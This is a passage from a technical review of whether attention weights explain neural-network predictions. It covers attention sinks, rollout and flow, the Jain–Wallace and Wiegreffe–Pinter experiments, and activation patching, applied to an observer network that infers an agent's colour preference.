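In the first four models, the sinks take between 0.29 and 0.77 of the attention on the image but contribute only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's length. When Zhang and colleagues altered the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted queries, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention moved to the text token that was already the main sink, and the object in question gained none. Even so, the most-attended image token was now on the object in 16 to 72 per cent of the images, whereas it had never been there before. In the original maps, tokens that hardly affected the answer had received more attention than the relevant region.

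The three Gemma-4 models have equally prominent sinks, but theirs dominate the output. Most of these models' layers attend only within a sliding window that doesn't reach the usual text sink, so image tokens become the sinks instead. The value vectors of these tokens have ordinary lengths. The ratio can exceed 1 because the other tokens' contributions partly cancel those of the sinks. The attention weights alone don't distinguish these sinks from the inert ones in the other models.

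Researchers disagree about what sinks do. Su and colleagues define sinks partly by their lack of information, which would exclude the Gemma-4 tokens if they turned out to be informative. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received an average of 0.708 of the attention but had a contribution of only 0.142. (The published table has the same numbers for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error. The 1-billion-parameter model has 0.632 and 0.243.) The first token's value vector also pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that it cancels the drift that builds up when a head gives a little weight to each of many irrelevant tokens.

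They support this with a formula for the length of the output. If the sink has weight $\alpha$ and value $\tilde v_1$, then

$$\lVert o\rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the length of the weighted average of the other values and $\gamma$ is its dot product with the sink's value. With $\kappa = 1$, $\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.06$, the output is shortest, at 0.27, when the sink has about 88 per cent of the weight. At 100 per cent it is longer, at 0.30. A passive sink would supposedly make the output shortest at 100 per cent. However, the formula also gives a minimum below 100 per cent when $\gamma$ is zero and the sink opposes nothing, so the dip is weak evidence for suppression.

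An intervention provides better evidence. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually reduced the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions became steadily worse. Removing a completely inert sink would not have had this effect. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the inert sinks in the first four vision-language models were image tokens, while the main text sink contributed between 0.38 and 0.66 of the output's length.

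In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink within single vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some sinks had values less than a fifth as long as the others, which let a head add almost nothing. Others had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Setting the value to zero made little difference for the first kind and a large difference for the second. Replacing a value of the second kind with a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than setting it to zero, so what these sinks add seems to depend little on the image. An observer's prediction could likewise depend on a slot being present without depending on what the actor did at that moment.

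ToMMY's plotted weights differ by a factor of only 1.6, so none of those slots is a sink in this sense. Transformer observers are more prone to sinks. If the first step of an episode takes 70 per cent of the weight and the pick-up takes 15, the pick-up has half of what remains, and the analyst should report both the 15 per cent and the half. Deleting the sink's slot is a poor way to test it, because the softmax would then multiply every other weight by 1/0.3, or 3.3. Fesser and colleagues saw this problem with the low-value sinks. Removing the attention to them disrupted the network much more than setting their values to zero, which leaves the other weights in that read unchanged.

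### Routes around the memory

The character embedding that Nguyen and colleagues gave ToMMY bypasses the memory read by three routes: directly to the prediction heads, through the last hidden state of the current episode, and through the ten queries. The route through the queries is easy to overlook because it passes through the attention module. An analyst who set all of $e_{\text{mental}}$ to zero would remove both the queries and the memory read, and might attribute the combined effect to the memory. Replacing only the retrieved vectors avoids this mistake.

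The character embedding also affects what the memory contains. It uses only the last state of each past episode, so it can include the colour only if the LSTM carries the colour from the pick-up to the final step. The same LSTM writes the memory slots, and although its gates could keep the colour in an internal cell and out of the states in between, the training objective doesn't reward this. A network that learns to get the colour from the embedding, which bypasses the memory, is therefore likely to fill the memory with copies of the colour too.

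If the prediction uses one of the routes that bypass the memory, replacing the retrieved vectors with those of an actor that prefers blue will not change the prediction from red, however high the weight on the red pick-up. Two routes may also be redundant, so that blocking either one changes little but blocking both changes the prediction. A null result for the memory alone would therefore not mean that the network does not use it.

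In a transformer, a *residual connection* around every attention layer adds the layer's output at each position to the vector already there, so information can pass through a layer even if no head in that layer attends to it.

### Events that spread across layers

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) points out that after a transformer's first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents a single input. A high weight on the pick-up's position in the last layer may therefore retrieve information that earlier layers moved there from other positions. The last layer may also put almost no weight on the pick-up because an earlier layer has already copied the colour to another position.

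Attention rollout is one of two corrections that Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed. It first allows for the residual connection by mixing each layer's attention matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is a sum over every path from input $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer, where each path contributes the product of its adjusted weights.

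A network with two layers and three positions shows the effect. Position 1 is the pick-up, position 2 is a later step in the corridor, and position 3 is the present. In the first layer, position 2 puts 0.8 of its weight on the pick-up and 0.2 on itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In the second layer, position 3 puts 0.9 on position 2 and 0.1 on itself. The adjusted weights are 0.45 from position 3 to position 2 and 0.40 from position 2 to the pick-up. Rollout therefore gives the pick-up 0.45 × 0.40, or 0.18, although its weight in the second layer rounds to zero.

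*Attention flow* treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between the final position and each input. The only path to the pick-up has capacities of 0.45 and 0.40, so its flow is 0.40. The flows to the corridor step and the present are 0.45 and 0.55. These scores add up to 1.40, so unlike rollout's scores, they are not shares of a whole. Flow also takes far longer to compute, with time growing as $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout.

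Rollout and flow both agree better than raw weights with gradient-based importance scores, according to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023). Mondal and Jagtap (2026) add in *In Transformer We Trust?* that rollout usually gives sharper maps and flow gives broader ones. The original rollout method represents residual connections with the identity matrix, so it does not ignore them, despite a criticism repeated in that review. However, it always gives them half the credit. If attention adds a vector only a tenth as long as the one already there, a split by length would give attention 9 per cent of the credit, not 50.

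Rollout ignores the stored values, so it would still give the pick-up in the example 0.18 if the pick-up's value in the first layer were zero and no colour had reached position 2. Flow has the same weakness. Norm-weighted attention and contribution weights would detect the zero value, but they describe one layer at a time and do not trace a layer's output back to the original events. None of these measures includes the feed-forward networks between attention layers, which can amplify a small part of a vector or discard a large one.

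Rollout and flow also do not depend on which answer the model gives. Mondal and Jagtap note that in an image of two dogs, rollout may highlight both when the model's prediction concerns only one. They describe an alternative by Chefer and colleagues that works backwards from a chosen output and can separate the two dogs. For an observer with several prediction heads, rollout would likewise produce one map for both the actor's favourite colour and its next move, even if the colour prediction depended on the pick-up and the move prediction on an unrelated turn.

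## What experiments on attention as explanation found

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most experiments used small text classifiers that are now outdated but have much the same structure as ToMMY. An LSTM reads a sequence, one attention layer averages its hidden states, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. The results are therefore highly relevant to observers like ToMMY, and an analyst can repeat nearly every test on a memory of past episodes.

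### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights show which words a prediction depends on, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. One such measure is the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Another is leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records the change in the output. Jain and Wallace compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

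With a bidirectional LSTM, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and the correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When a layer that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlations because each of its states can contain information from the whole text. The network without an LSTM was about as accurate at classification but much worse at answering questions.

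Kendall's τ is a poor measure for a long memory because it gives every pair of slots equal weight. If 3 slots out of 300 are revealing, 98 per cent of the pairs contain no revealing slot. Two rankings could both put the same three slots at the top and still have a correlation of about 0.02 if they ordered the rest at random. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words add noise, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, despite the same noise.

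To run the test on an observer, the analyst can delete each step of a past episode in turn, run the whole network again and record how much the predicted preference changes. The comparison should focus on the steps ranked highest by attention weight and those ranked highest by change in prediction. If the pick-up has the highest weight but deleting it changes the prediction no more than deleting a step in the corridor, that counts against the claim that the model uses the revealing moment. The memory should contain only one pick-up, since a second one of the same colour could supply the same information.

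### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. One negative film review had a high weight on the word "waste", but shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The change was also small in many other texts where a single word had a large weight.

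They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69 in their units, and often found alternatives close to that maximum. In the film review, the weight could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" would be misleading.

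Hospital notes about patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the model's predictions for these notes a lot, and very different weights that gave the same prediction were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of the disease. A pick-up is similarly rare and decisive, so the diabetes result may be a better guide to ToMMY's preference task than the film-review results.

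To test a model with a memory, the analyst shuffles the reading weights among the slots, leaves the stored values unchanged and checks whether the predicted colour changes. A small change would be unsurprising for ToMMY, because its plotted weights are so even that shuffling them could move at most about 24 per cent of the total weight. The test is more informative for an observer that puts much of its weight on the pick-up. If all of that weight can move to steps in the corridor without changing the prediction, the peak is not evidence that the model needed to read the pick-up slots.

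### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a lower standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer and ignoring how the encoder had produced those inputs. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

A little algebra shows what this does to a read. Let $M$ be the weight mass on the erased slots, $\bar v_R$ the weighted average of their values, and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ the weighted average of the others. The read changes from $r$ to $r'$, where

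$$r' - r = M\,(\bar v_{\text{rest}} - \bar v_R)$$

The change is small if the erased slots had little weight, or if the remaining slots contain much the same information.

Serrano and Smith first erased a single attention weight. Their main model processed a document sentence by sentence and usually attended over ten sentences or fewer. On questions from Yahoo Answers, 8.7 per cent of decisions changed when the highest weight was erased but not when a random weight was, and the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent of cases. Erasing the highest weight therefore changed the decision more often, but on all four datasets, neither erasure changed it in 84 to 90 per cent of cases.

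They then erased weights, starting with the highest, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by weight usually did better than a random order, but often much worse than ranking by gradient, which is how quickly the model's confidence in its answer would change with each weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Some models' decisions didn't change until nearly all the weights were erased.

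Decisions changed much sooner than with a recurrent encoder when the encoder gave each word's vector information only from its close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by weight was about as good as ranking by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence over many positions.

To apply the same procedure to a memory, the analyst erases slots in order of attention weight until the predicted colour changes, then repeats this with a random order and an order based on gradients. Erasing all the slots around the pick-up tests the claim more directly. If the predicted colour doesn't change, or if erasing by attention weight takes at least as many erasures as erasing at random, the model probably didn't need to retrieve the colour from those slots. It may still have learned the colour from the pick-up,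 because the LSTM can copy it to later slots. To check this, the analyst has to edit the pick-up itself and re-encode the episode.

Researchers still use this test, and the results sometimes favour attention. *CVTA* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts irregular time series, erasing either the three variables with the highest weights or the three with the lowest. Erasing the lowest had almost no effect on the error, and the study concludes that the weights are faithful. But by the formula above, erasing very small weights can barely change the read, whatever the model has learned. Comparing the results with erasure in a random or gradient-based order would be a more demanding test. The design does suit observers, because it doesn't require a decision that can flip. An analyst could use it on a predicted map of future positions, preferably measuring the change in the map itself, since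 the error also depends on the actual positions.

### Uniform weights, new seeds and a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand do not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which made them easier to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that either keep the weights connected to a trained model or measure how useful the weights are.

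They first retrained the classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a prediction that doesn't need it. The table below gives the F1 scores for the other four.

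| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
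| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Training a version with uniform reading weights would be the natural first test for ToMMY, whose plotted weights are already close to uniform. If that version predicted the preference equally well, there would be no reason to think that selecting the pick-up matters for this task. The result would not prove that the original network ignores its weights, but better accuracy would no longer be an argument for them.

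Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. The attention weights were similar across seeds on sentences from film reviews, but varied widely on notes about patients without diabetes. This made the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found on those notes less surprising. The same test can be applied to an observer by training it with several seeds and checking whether equally accurate networks all peak at the pick-up. If half of them peak elsewhere, the task doesn't require a peak at the pick-up, and whether one appears depends on the training run.

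Their third test gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple model that processes each word on its own. The simple model did better with these weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. On the diabetes notes, its score rose from 0.404 with uniform weights to 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights therefore pick out informative words, and this result remains some of the best evidence for attention as explanation.

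The equivalent for an observer is a small network that sees each past step separately, combines the steps using ToMMY's overall weights and predicts the colour. If it does no better than with uniform weights, ToMMY's weights are not selecting the revealing moments. Success would show only that the weights are useful, not that ToMMY uses what it reads. The weights could also leak the answer, because ToMMY's queries contain the character embedding. If ToMMY had already inferred red from the embedding, it could put more weight on red objects, and the small network would do better because of that earlier inference.

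### Training a model to attend elsewhere

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat y$ stands for the output probabilities, $\alpha$ for the attention weights, $a$ for the new model and $b$ for the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' output probabilities. KL is the relative entropy, which grows as their attention weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that divergence.

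For each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a model that matched the original's F1 score even though its attention weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4. On whole film reviews, for example, the score was 0.906 and the divergence 0.405. But making the weights more different usually reduced the accuracy of the imitation more than the text-by-text search had suggested.

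The simple model also performed poorly when given the adversarial weights, except on the anaemia notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training learns something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily replace. The comparison is slightly uneven because the adversarial weights in this test came from models pushed harder towards divergence, which had already reduced the adversary's own score on the diabetes notes to 0.690. The result is clearer on whole film reviews, where the adversary itself scored 0.905 but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

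One likely explanation is that the adversary attends to uninformative words whose LSTM states contain information from informative ones. An observer could likewise read the colour from a step in the corridor.

An analyst can test whether accurate prediction requires an attention peak at the pick-up by adding a penalty for attention weight there to the observer's training loss. If the penalised observer predicts equally well with almost no weight on the pick-up, the architecture can solve the task without the peak. This wouldn't show how the original observer solves the task, but it would mean that accurate predictions and a peak at the pick-up aren't enough to establish that it relies on the peak.

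How much such alternatives matter depends on what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace see a serious problem if two very different heat maps fit the same prediction, because they cannot both identify what was responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second one does not make it false. They concede that anyone who wants the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs can reasonably require the explanation to be unique. Jain and Wallace allow that several explanations may be valid, but think a model should then highlight all of them.

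For an observer network, whether alternative attention weights undermine an explanation depends on where they fall. Suppose the agent picks up a red object in each of two past episodes, and the network attends to the first pick-up. Moving the weight to the second would give the same prediction, but it wouldn't undermine the explanation, because either event reveals the agent's preference. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed something similar in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, where the alternative weights moved to another occurrence of the right kind of word. An analyst should therefore search only for alternatives that give the same prediction with almost no weight on any revealing moment. Finding one would not prove that the network ignored the pick-up, but it would refute the argument that the network must have used the pick-up to make its prediction.

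### Measuring importance directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose at all. If developers want to know which inputs a prediction depends on, they can use methods designed to measure exactly that. One of these multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$\text{importance}_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t$$

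Here $x_t$ is the vector for input $t$ and $f$ is the model's score for its answer. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the input, while the product estimates how much the actual input contributed to the score. Computing the product takes one backward pass through the network, so using attention weights instead saves little effort.

They argue mainly that most of these methods cover the whole path from the input to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it. This matters for ToMMY because the importance of the pick-up would include its effect through the character embedding as well as through the memory. The analyst can isolate the part that passes through the memory by blocking the gradient at the embedding. If the pick-up has a high reading weight but little importance through the memory, that counts against the claim.

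Importance methods also have problems. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One assumption is the reference to which a method compares an input. If the reference is an episode in which the actor picks up a blue ball, the importance of the red pick-up reflects its colour. If the reference is an empty floor, the importance also reflects that a pick-up happened.

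*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines common measures of faithfulness that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, an observer may have two red pick-ups in memory, either of which is enough to support its prediction. An explanation that highlights only one does well if the test is whether that event alone preserves the prediction, but badly if the test is whether removing it changes the prediction. The analyst should choose the measure beforehand, as with the list of revealing moments.

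### Whether heat maps help people

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 participants into nine groups and showed them a network's classifications of bird photographs. Eight groups also each saw a different type of explanation, and the ninth saw none. Participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

Five of the eight types of explanation were heat maps, and the groups that saw them did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Explanations that used concepts such as stripes, or showed what would have changed the answer, worked better. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the usefulness of the other three types between 6.1 and 7.4.

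Despite its title, this study tested heat maps from importance methods, not attention weights. These methods included one of the types that Bastings and Filippova recommend. The network, VGG-16, has no attention layer of the kind discussed here. The result therefore concerns how useful heat maps are to people without technical training. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) notes that the study did not examine faithfulness.

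A version for observers would show people several episodes, with or without a plot of the reading weights, and ask them to predict the observer's answers in new episodes, including its mistakes. If the plots didn't help, that would be a reason not to rely on them for communication. It would not be evidence against the claim that the model reads the revealing moment, because a correct plot may still not help people predict the answers.

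### From text classifiers to observers and transformers

One difference from the 2019 classifiers favours attention in ToMMY: its weights depend on a query from the current episode, whereas a classifier with a single text receives no separate question. Bastings and Filippova report a criticism by Vashishth and colleagues that attention matters less in such classifiers than in tasks with two sequences. For example, uniform weights seriously damage a translation model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also note that Jain and Wallace's question-answering model for news articles was hard to manipulate by shuffling. Looking up a past event, as ToMMY does, is more like these tasks than like classifying film reviews. However, ToMMY's prediction heads can bypass the memory by using the character embedding, and the classifiers had no similar bypass.

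The results from the classifiers apply less directly to deep transformers, although the problem of mixed information remains. In the classifiers, everything the output layer received passed through one set of weights, so an experimenter could replace that set and observe the full effect. In a transformer with 48 heads, changing one head leaves 47 others and the residual connections, which may supply the same information. Fixing all the heads at uniform weights would be a much more drastic change than it was in the classifiers. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently, and they tested only the last attention layer of each model.

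Recent tests on transformers suggest that raw attention weights contain useful but incomplete information. Eggen and colleagues masked the words that BERT's raw weights ranked highest, and the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.134. When they multiplied the weights by their gradients before ranking the words, the average fall was 0.227, about the same as the 0.219 for SHAP, a slower method that runs the model repeatedly with different words masked. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also finds that combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone.

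Agreement with human judgement is weaker. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared raw attention from BERT's last layer with the words people had marked as important. On film-review sentences, attention had an F1 score of 0.327, against 0.258 for random selection. On judgements of grammar, it scored 0.353, below the random score of 0.387. A small network trained on the human marks to combine the attention heads scored 0.398 on the reviews and 0.468 on grammar. These scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with the human marks, so they do not show which words BERT relied on.

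Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also learned how to combine the heads, but from the model's own behaviour. They deleted random parts of the input, measured how the probability of a language model's response changed, and fitted a coefficient $\theta_h$ to each head. The importance of part $i$ of a new input is then

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, w_i^{(h)}$$

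where $w_i^{(h)}$ is the total weight that head $h$ gives to that part, averaged over the words of the response. This performed about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new example, even where a plain average over the heads was inaccurate. An analyst could fit such coefficients by deleting random steps from past episodes. If the head that peaks at the pick-up had a coefficient near zero, its peak would say little about the prediction. The deletions are what make the scores credible, while the weights make them cheap to compute.

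Increasing the attention to certain inputs does not necessarily change what a model does with them. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of punctuation marks and words such as "of" and "the" before the softmax. The weight on them rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but the predictions of GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not improve. The evidence is limited, because the average weight in the LLaMA model rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the increase only at short distances, although they also report null results at long ones. In an observer, the analyst could add a constant to the scores of the pick-up's slots and check whether the predicted probability of the right colour rises. If the weight on those slots increased substantially and the probability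 stayed the same, even in episodes where the observer was unsure, that would count against the claim.

Critics of these manipulations still raise Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Eggen and colleagues argue that changing weights without retraining breaks the connection between parts of a network that learned together. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this concern into a definition, calling an explanation faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model's training prepared it for. The concern is more serious when a manipulation changes the prediction than when it doesn't, because the unfamiliar internal state may have caused the change.

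Researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation, but they increasingly check attention weights against the model's output. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, the dispute helped shift research from visualising attention to intervening on it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts that an explanation need not be the only one, but still removes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predicted law changes. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) treats a change in attention as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a change in what its model generates, and pairs every measurement of attention with a controlled comparison of outputs.

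## Changing the past and watching the prediction

An analyst can test whether a prediction depends on a past event by changing the event and running the observer again. The change can be as small as hiding one memory slot or as large as replacing everything the observer has seen of the actor. Hiding the slot and rewriting the event test different things, so they can give opposite results for the same network.

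### From one slot to the whole past

The weakest intervention masks one slot for every query, as in Serrano and Smith's erasure test. It tests whether the prediction depends on that slot while the rest of the memory is still available. It shows little about whether the prediction depends on the event itself, because later slots may hold copies of the ball's colour.

Blocking everything that attention retrieves from the past tests whether the prediction needs any of it. In ToMMY, the analyst would replace all ten retrieved vectors and leave the queries and the character embedding unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, so zeros are not necessarily a neutral replacement.

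Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for comparing replacements. Let $a$ be one internal number in the original run and $a'$ the same number in a matched run with the opposite content. A replacement value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The original value has a dose of 1, the midpoint $m$ has a dose of 0, and the opposite value has a dose of −1. Suppose the number is 5 after a red pick-up and 3 after a blue one. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between the colours. Setting it to zero after a red pick-up gives a dose of −4, four times as far on the blue side of the midpoint as a real blue pick-up. The midpoint is therefore the better choice for blocking the colour.

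To test whether the prediction depends on the event by any route, the analyst changes the red ball to blue in the recording and re-encodes the episode, so that the change reaches every slot and the character embedding. The analyst must take the prediction from a moment before the current episode reveals the colour. If the memory holds several past episodes with red pick-ups, the analyst should edit them all, or the observer will receive mixed evidence.

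Replacing the actor's past episodes with those of another actor that prefers blue shows how much the prediction depends on the actor's past as a whole. This gives a standard for judging the effect of editing a single event. The swap changes more than the edit but is less specific, because the other actor may also see further or take different routes. Studies of traffic prediction make a similarly broad change when they remove a whole road user from the scene.

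*Activation patching*, also called interchange intervention, gives the strongest evidence about how the information travels. The analyst runs the network on one input, saves some internal states, and inserts them into a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If inserting one layer's states from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, those states carry information about the landmark. Researchers have also applied activation patching to language models that read stories about false beliefs.

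For an observer, the two inputs would be the red episode and its blue twin. Inserting blue states into the red run tests whether the original states were necessary for predicting red. Inserting red states into the blue run tests whether they are sufficient to produce that prediction. The two tests can give different results. If either the memory or the character embedding is enough to produce red, removing the red information from one of them changes nothing, but inserting it into either one makes the network predict red. If the network needs both, removing the information from either one changes the prediction, but inserting it into only one has no effect. Testing in only one direction could therefore miss a route by which the information reaches the prediction.

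### Measuring the effect

A suitable measure is the change in the log-probability of the original goal $g$:

$$\text{effect} = \log_2 P_{\text{changed}}(g) - \log_2 P_{\text{original}}(g)$$

An effect of −1 bit means that the intervention halved the probability. Plain differences in probability are harder to compare. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a network's raw score for an answer can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice of measure affects conclusions about where information is. In that study, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by differences between raw scores.

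Log-probability hardly changes near certainty, so it is useful to report the change in log-odds as well. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is only 0.14 bits of log-probability, but the odds drop from 99:1 to 9:1, a change of 3.5 bits in log-odds. The analyst should also check where the lost probability went. If the edit turns a red ball blue and the probability moves to blue, the observer has followed the edit. If the probability spreads evenly over all the other colours, the edit may simply have disrupted the network.

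Two controls help rule out disruption. An edit can be compared with one of the same size at an uninformative moment, such as changing the colour of a ball the actor ignored. Masking the pick-up slot can be compared with masking a corridor slot that has the same attention weight.

The edited episode should also be realistic. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a network's response to an input unlike its training data may reflect its prior tendencies rather than the removal of evidence. If only the pick-up frame changes, the actor walks towards a red ball and ends up holding a blue one, which never happens in training. Swapping the colours of the red and blue balls throughout the episode avoids this. If the simulator treats all colours alike, the new episode is as probable as the original. But the swap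 also changes the colour of the ball the actor approaches, so it tests the whole sequence of choosing and picking up a ball rather than the pick-up alone. The control should therefore swap the colours of two balls that the actor ignores and that are visible for about as long.

### An invented example

Suppose an observer built like ToMMY has seen one past episode, in which the actor picked up a red ball. There are four possible colours, and the pick-up slot has 60 per cent of the reading weight. The numbers in this example are invented.

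| Change | P(red) | Change in log-probability (bits) | Change in log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the pick-up slot | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Block the whole read | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Recolour ignored balls and re-encode | 0.85 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Turn the chosen ball blue and re-encode | 0.12 | −2.84 | −5.49 |
| Swap in a blue-preferring actor's episode | 0.10 | −3.10 | −5.79 |
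| Patch in the retrieved vectors from the blue run | 0.72 | −0.26 | −1.26 |
| Patch in the character embedding from the blue run | 0.25 | −1.78 | −4.20 |

The prediction depends on the pick-up but hardly on that slot. An analyst who used only masking would conclude that the pick-up was unimportant, and one who used only the edit might take it as proof that the attention peak explains the prediction. The control edit has almost no effect, so disruption does not explain the fall to 0.12. Editing this one ball's colour has nearly as large an effect as the swap, so that colour accounts for most of the past's effect on the observer's prediction.

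The two patches show how the colour reaches the prediction. When the analyst patches the embedding, the retrieved vectors keep their values from the red run. Patching both together would reproduce the edited run exactly. In log-odds, the separate effects of −1.26 and −4.20 add up to almost the whole effect of the edit, so about three quarters of it passes through the character embedding. In log-probability, they add up to −2.04, well short of the full effect of −2.84, which is another reason to report log-odds. In a real network, the effects may not add up this closely, because one route may replace or amplify the other.

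### Reading the weight and the effect together

The same combination of weight and effect has a different meaning depending on whether the analyst masked the slot or edited the event.

| Weight on the event's slot | Size of the effect | If the analyst masked the slot | If the analyst edited the event and re-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The prediction needs what the slot contains, which may include earlier events | The prediction depends on the event, though perhaps not through this slot |
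| High | Small | Later layers do not use the slot, or other slots or routes supply the same information (redundancy) | The model does not use the event, or another event reveals the same goal (redundancy) |
| Low | Large | The stored value is large enough to outweigh its low weight, or masking disrupted the network | The information reaches the prediction through other slots or around the memory |
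| Low | Small | The prediction does not need the slot, but may still depend on the event | The model probably does not use the event, unless another event makes it redundant |

The invented observer is in the second row for masking and the first row for editing. The analyst can remove or edit all the suspected copies together to tell whether the information is redundant or unused.

### Testing claims about game-playing agents

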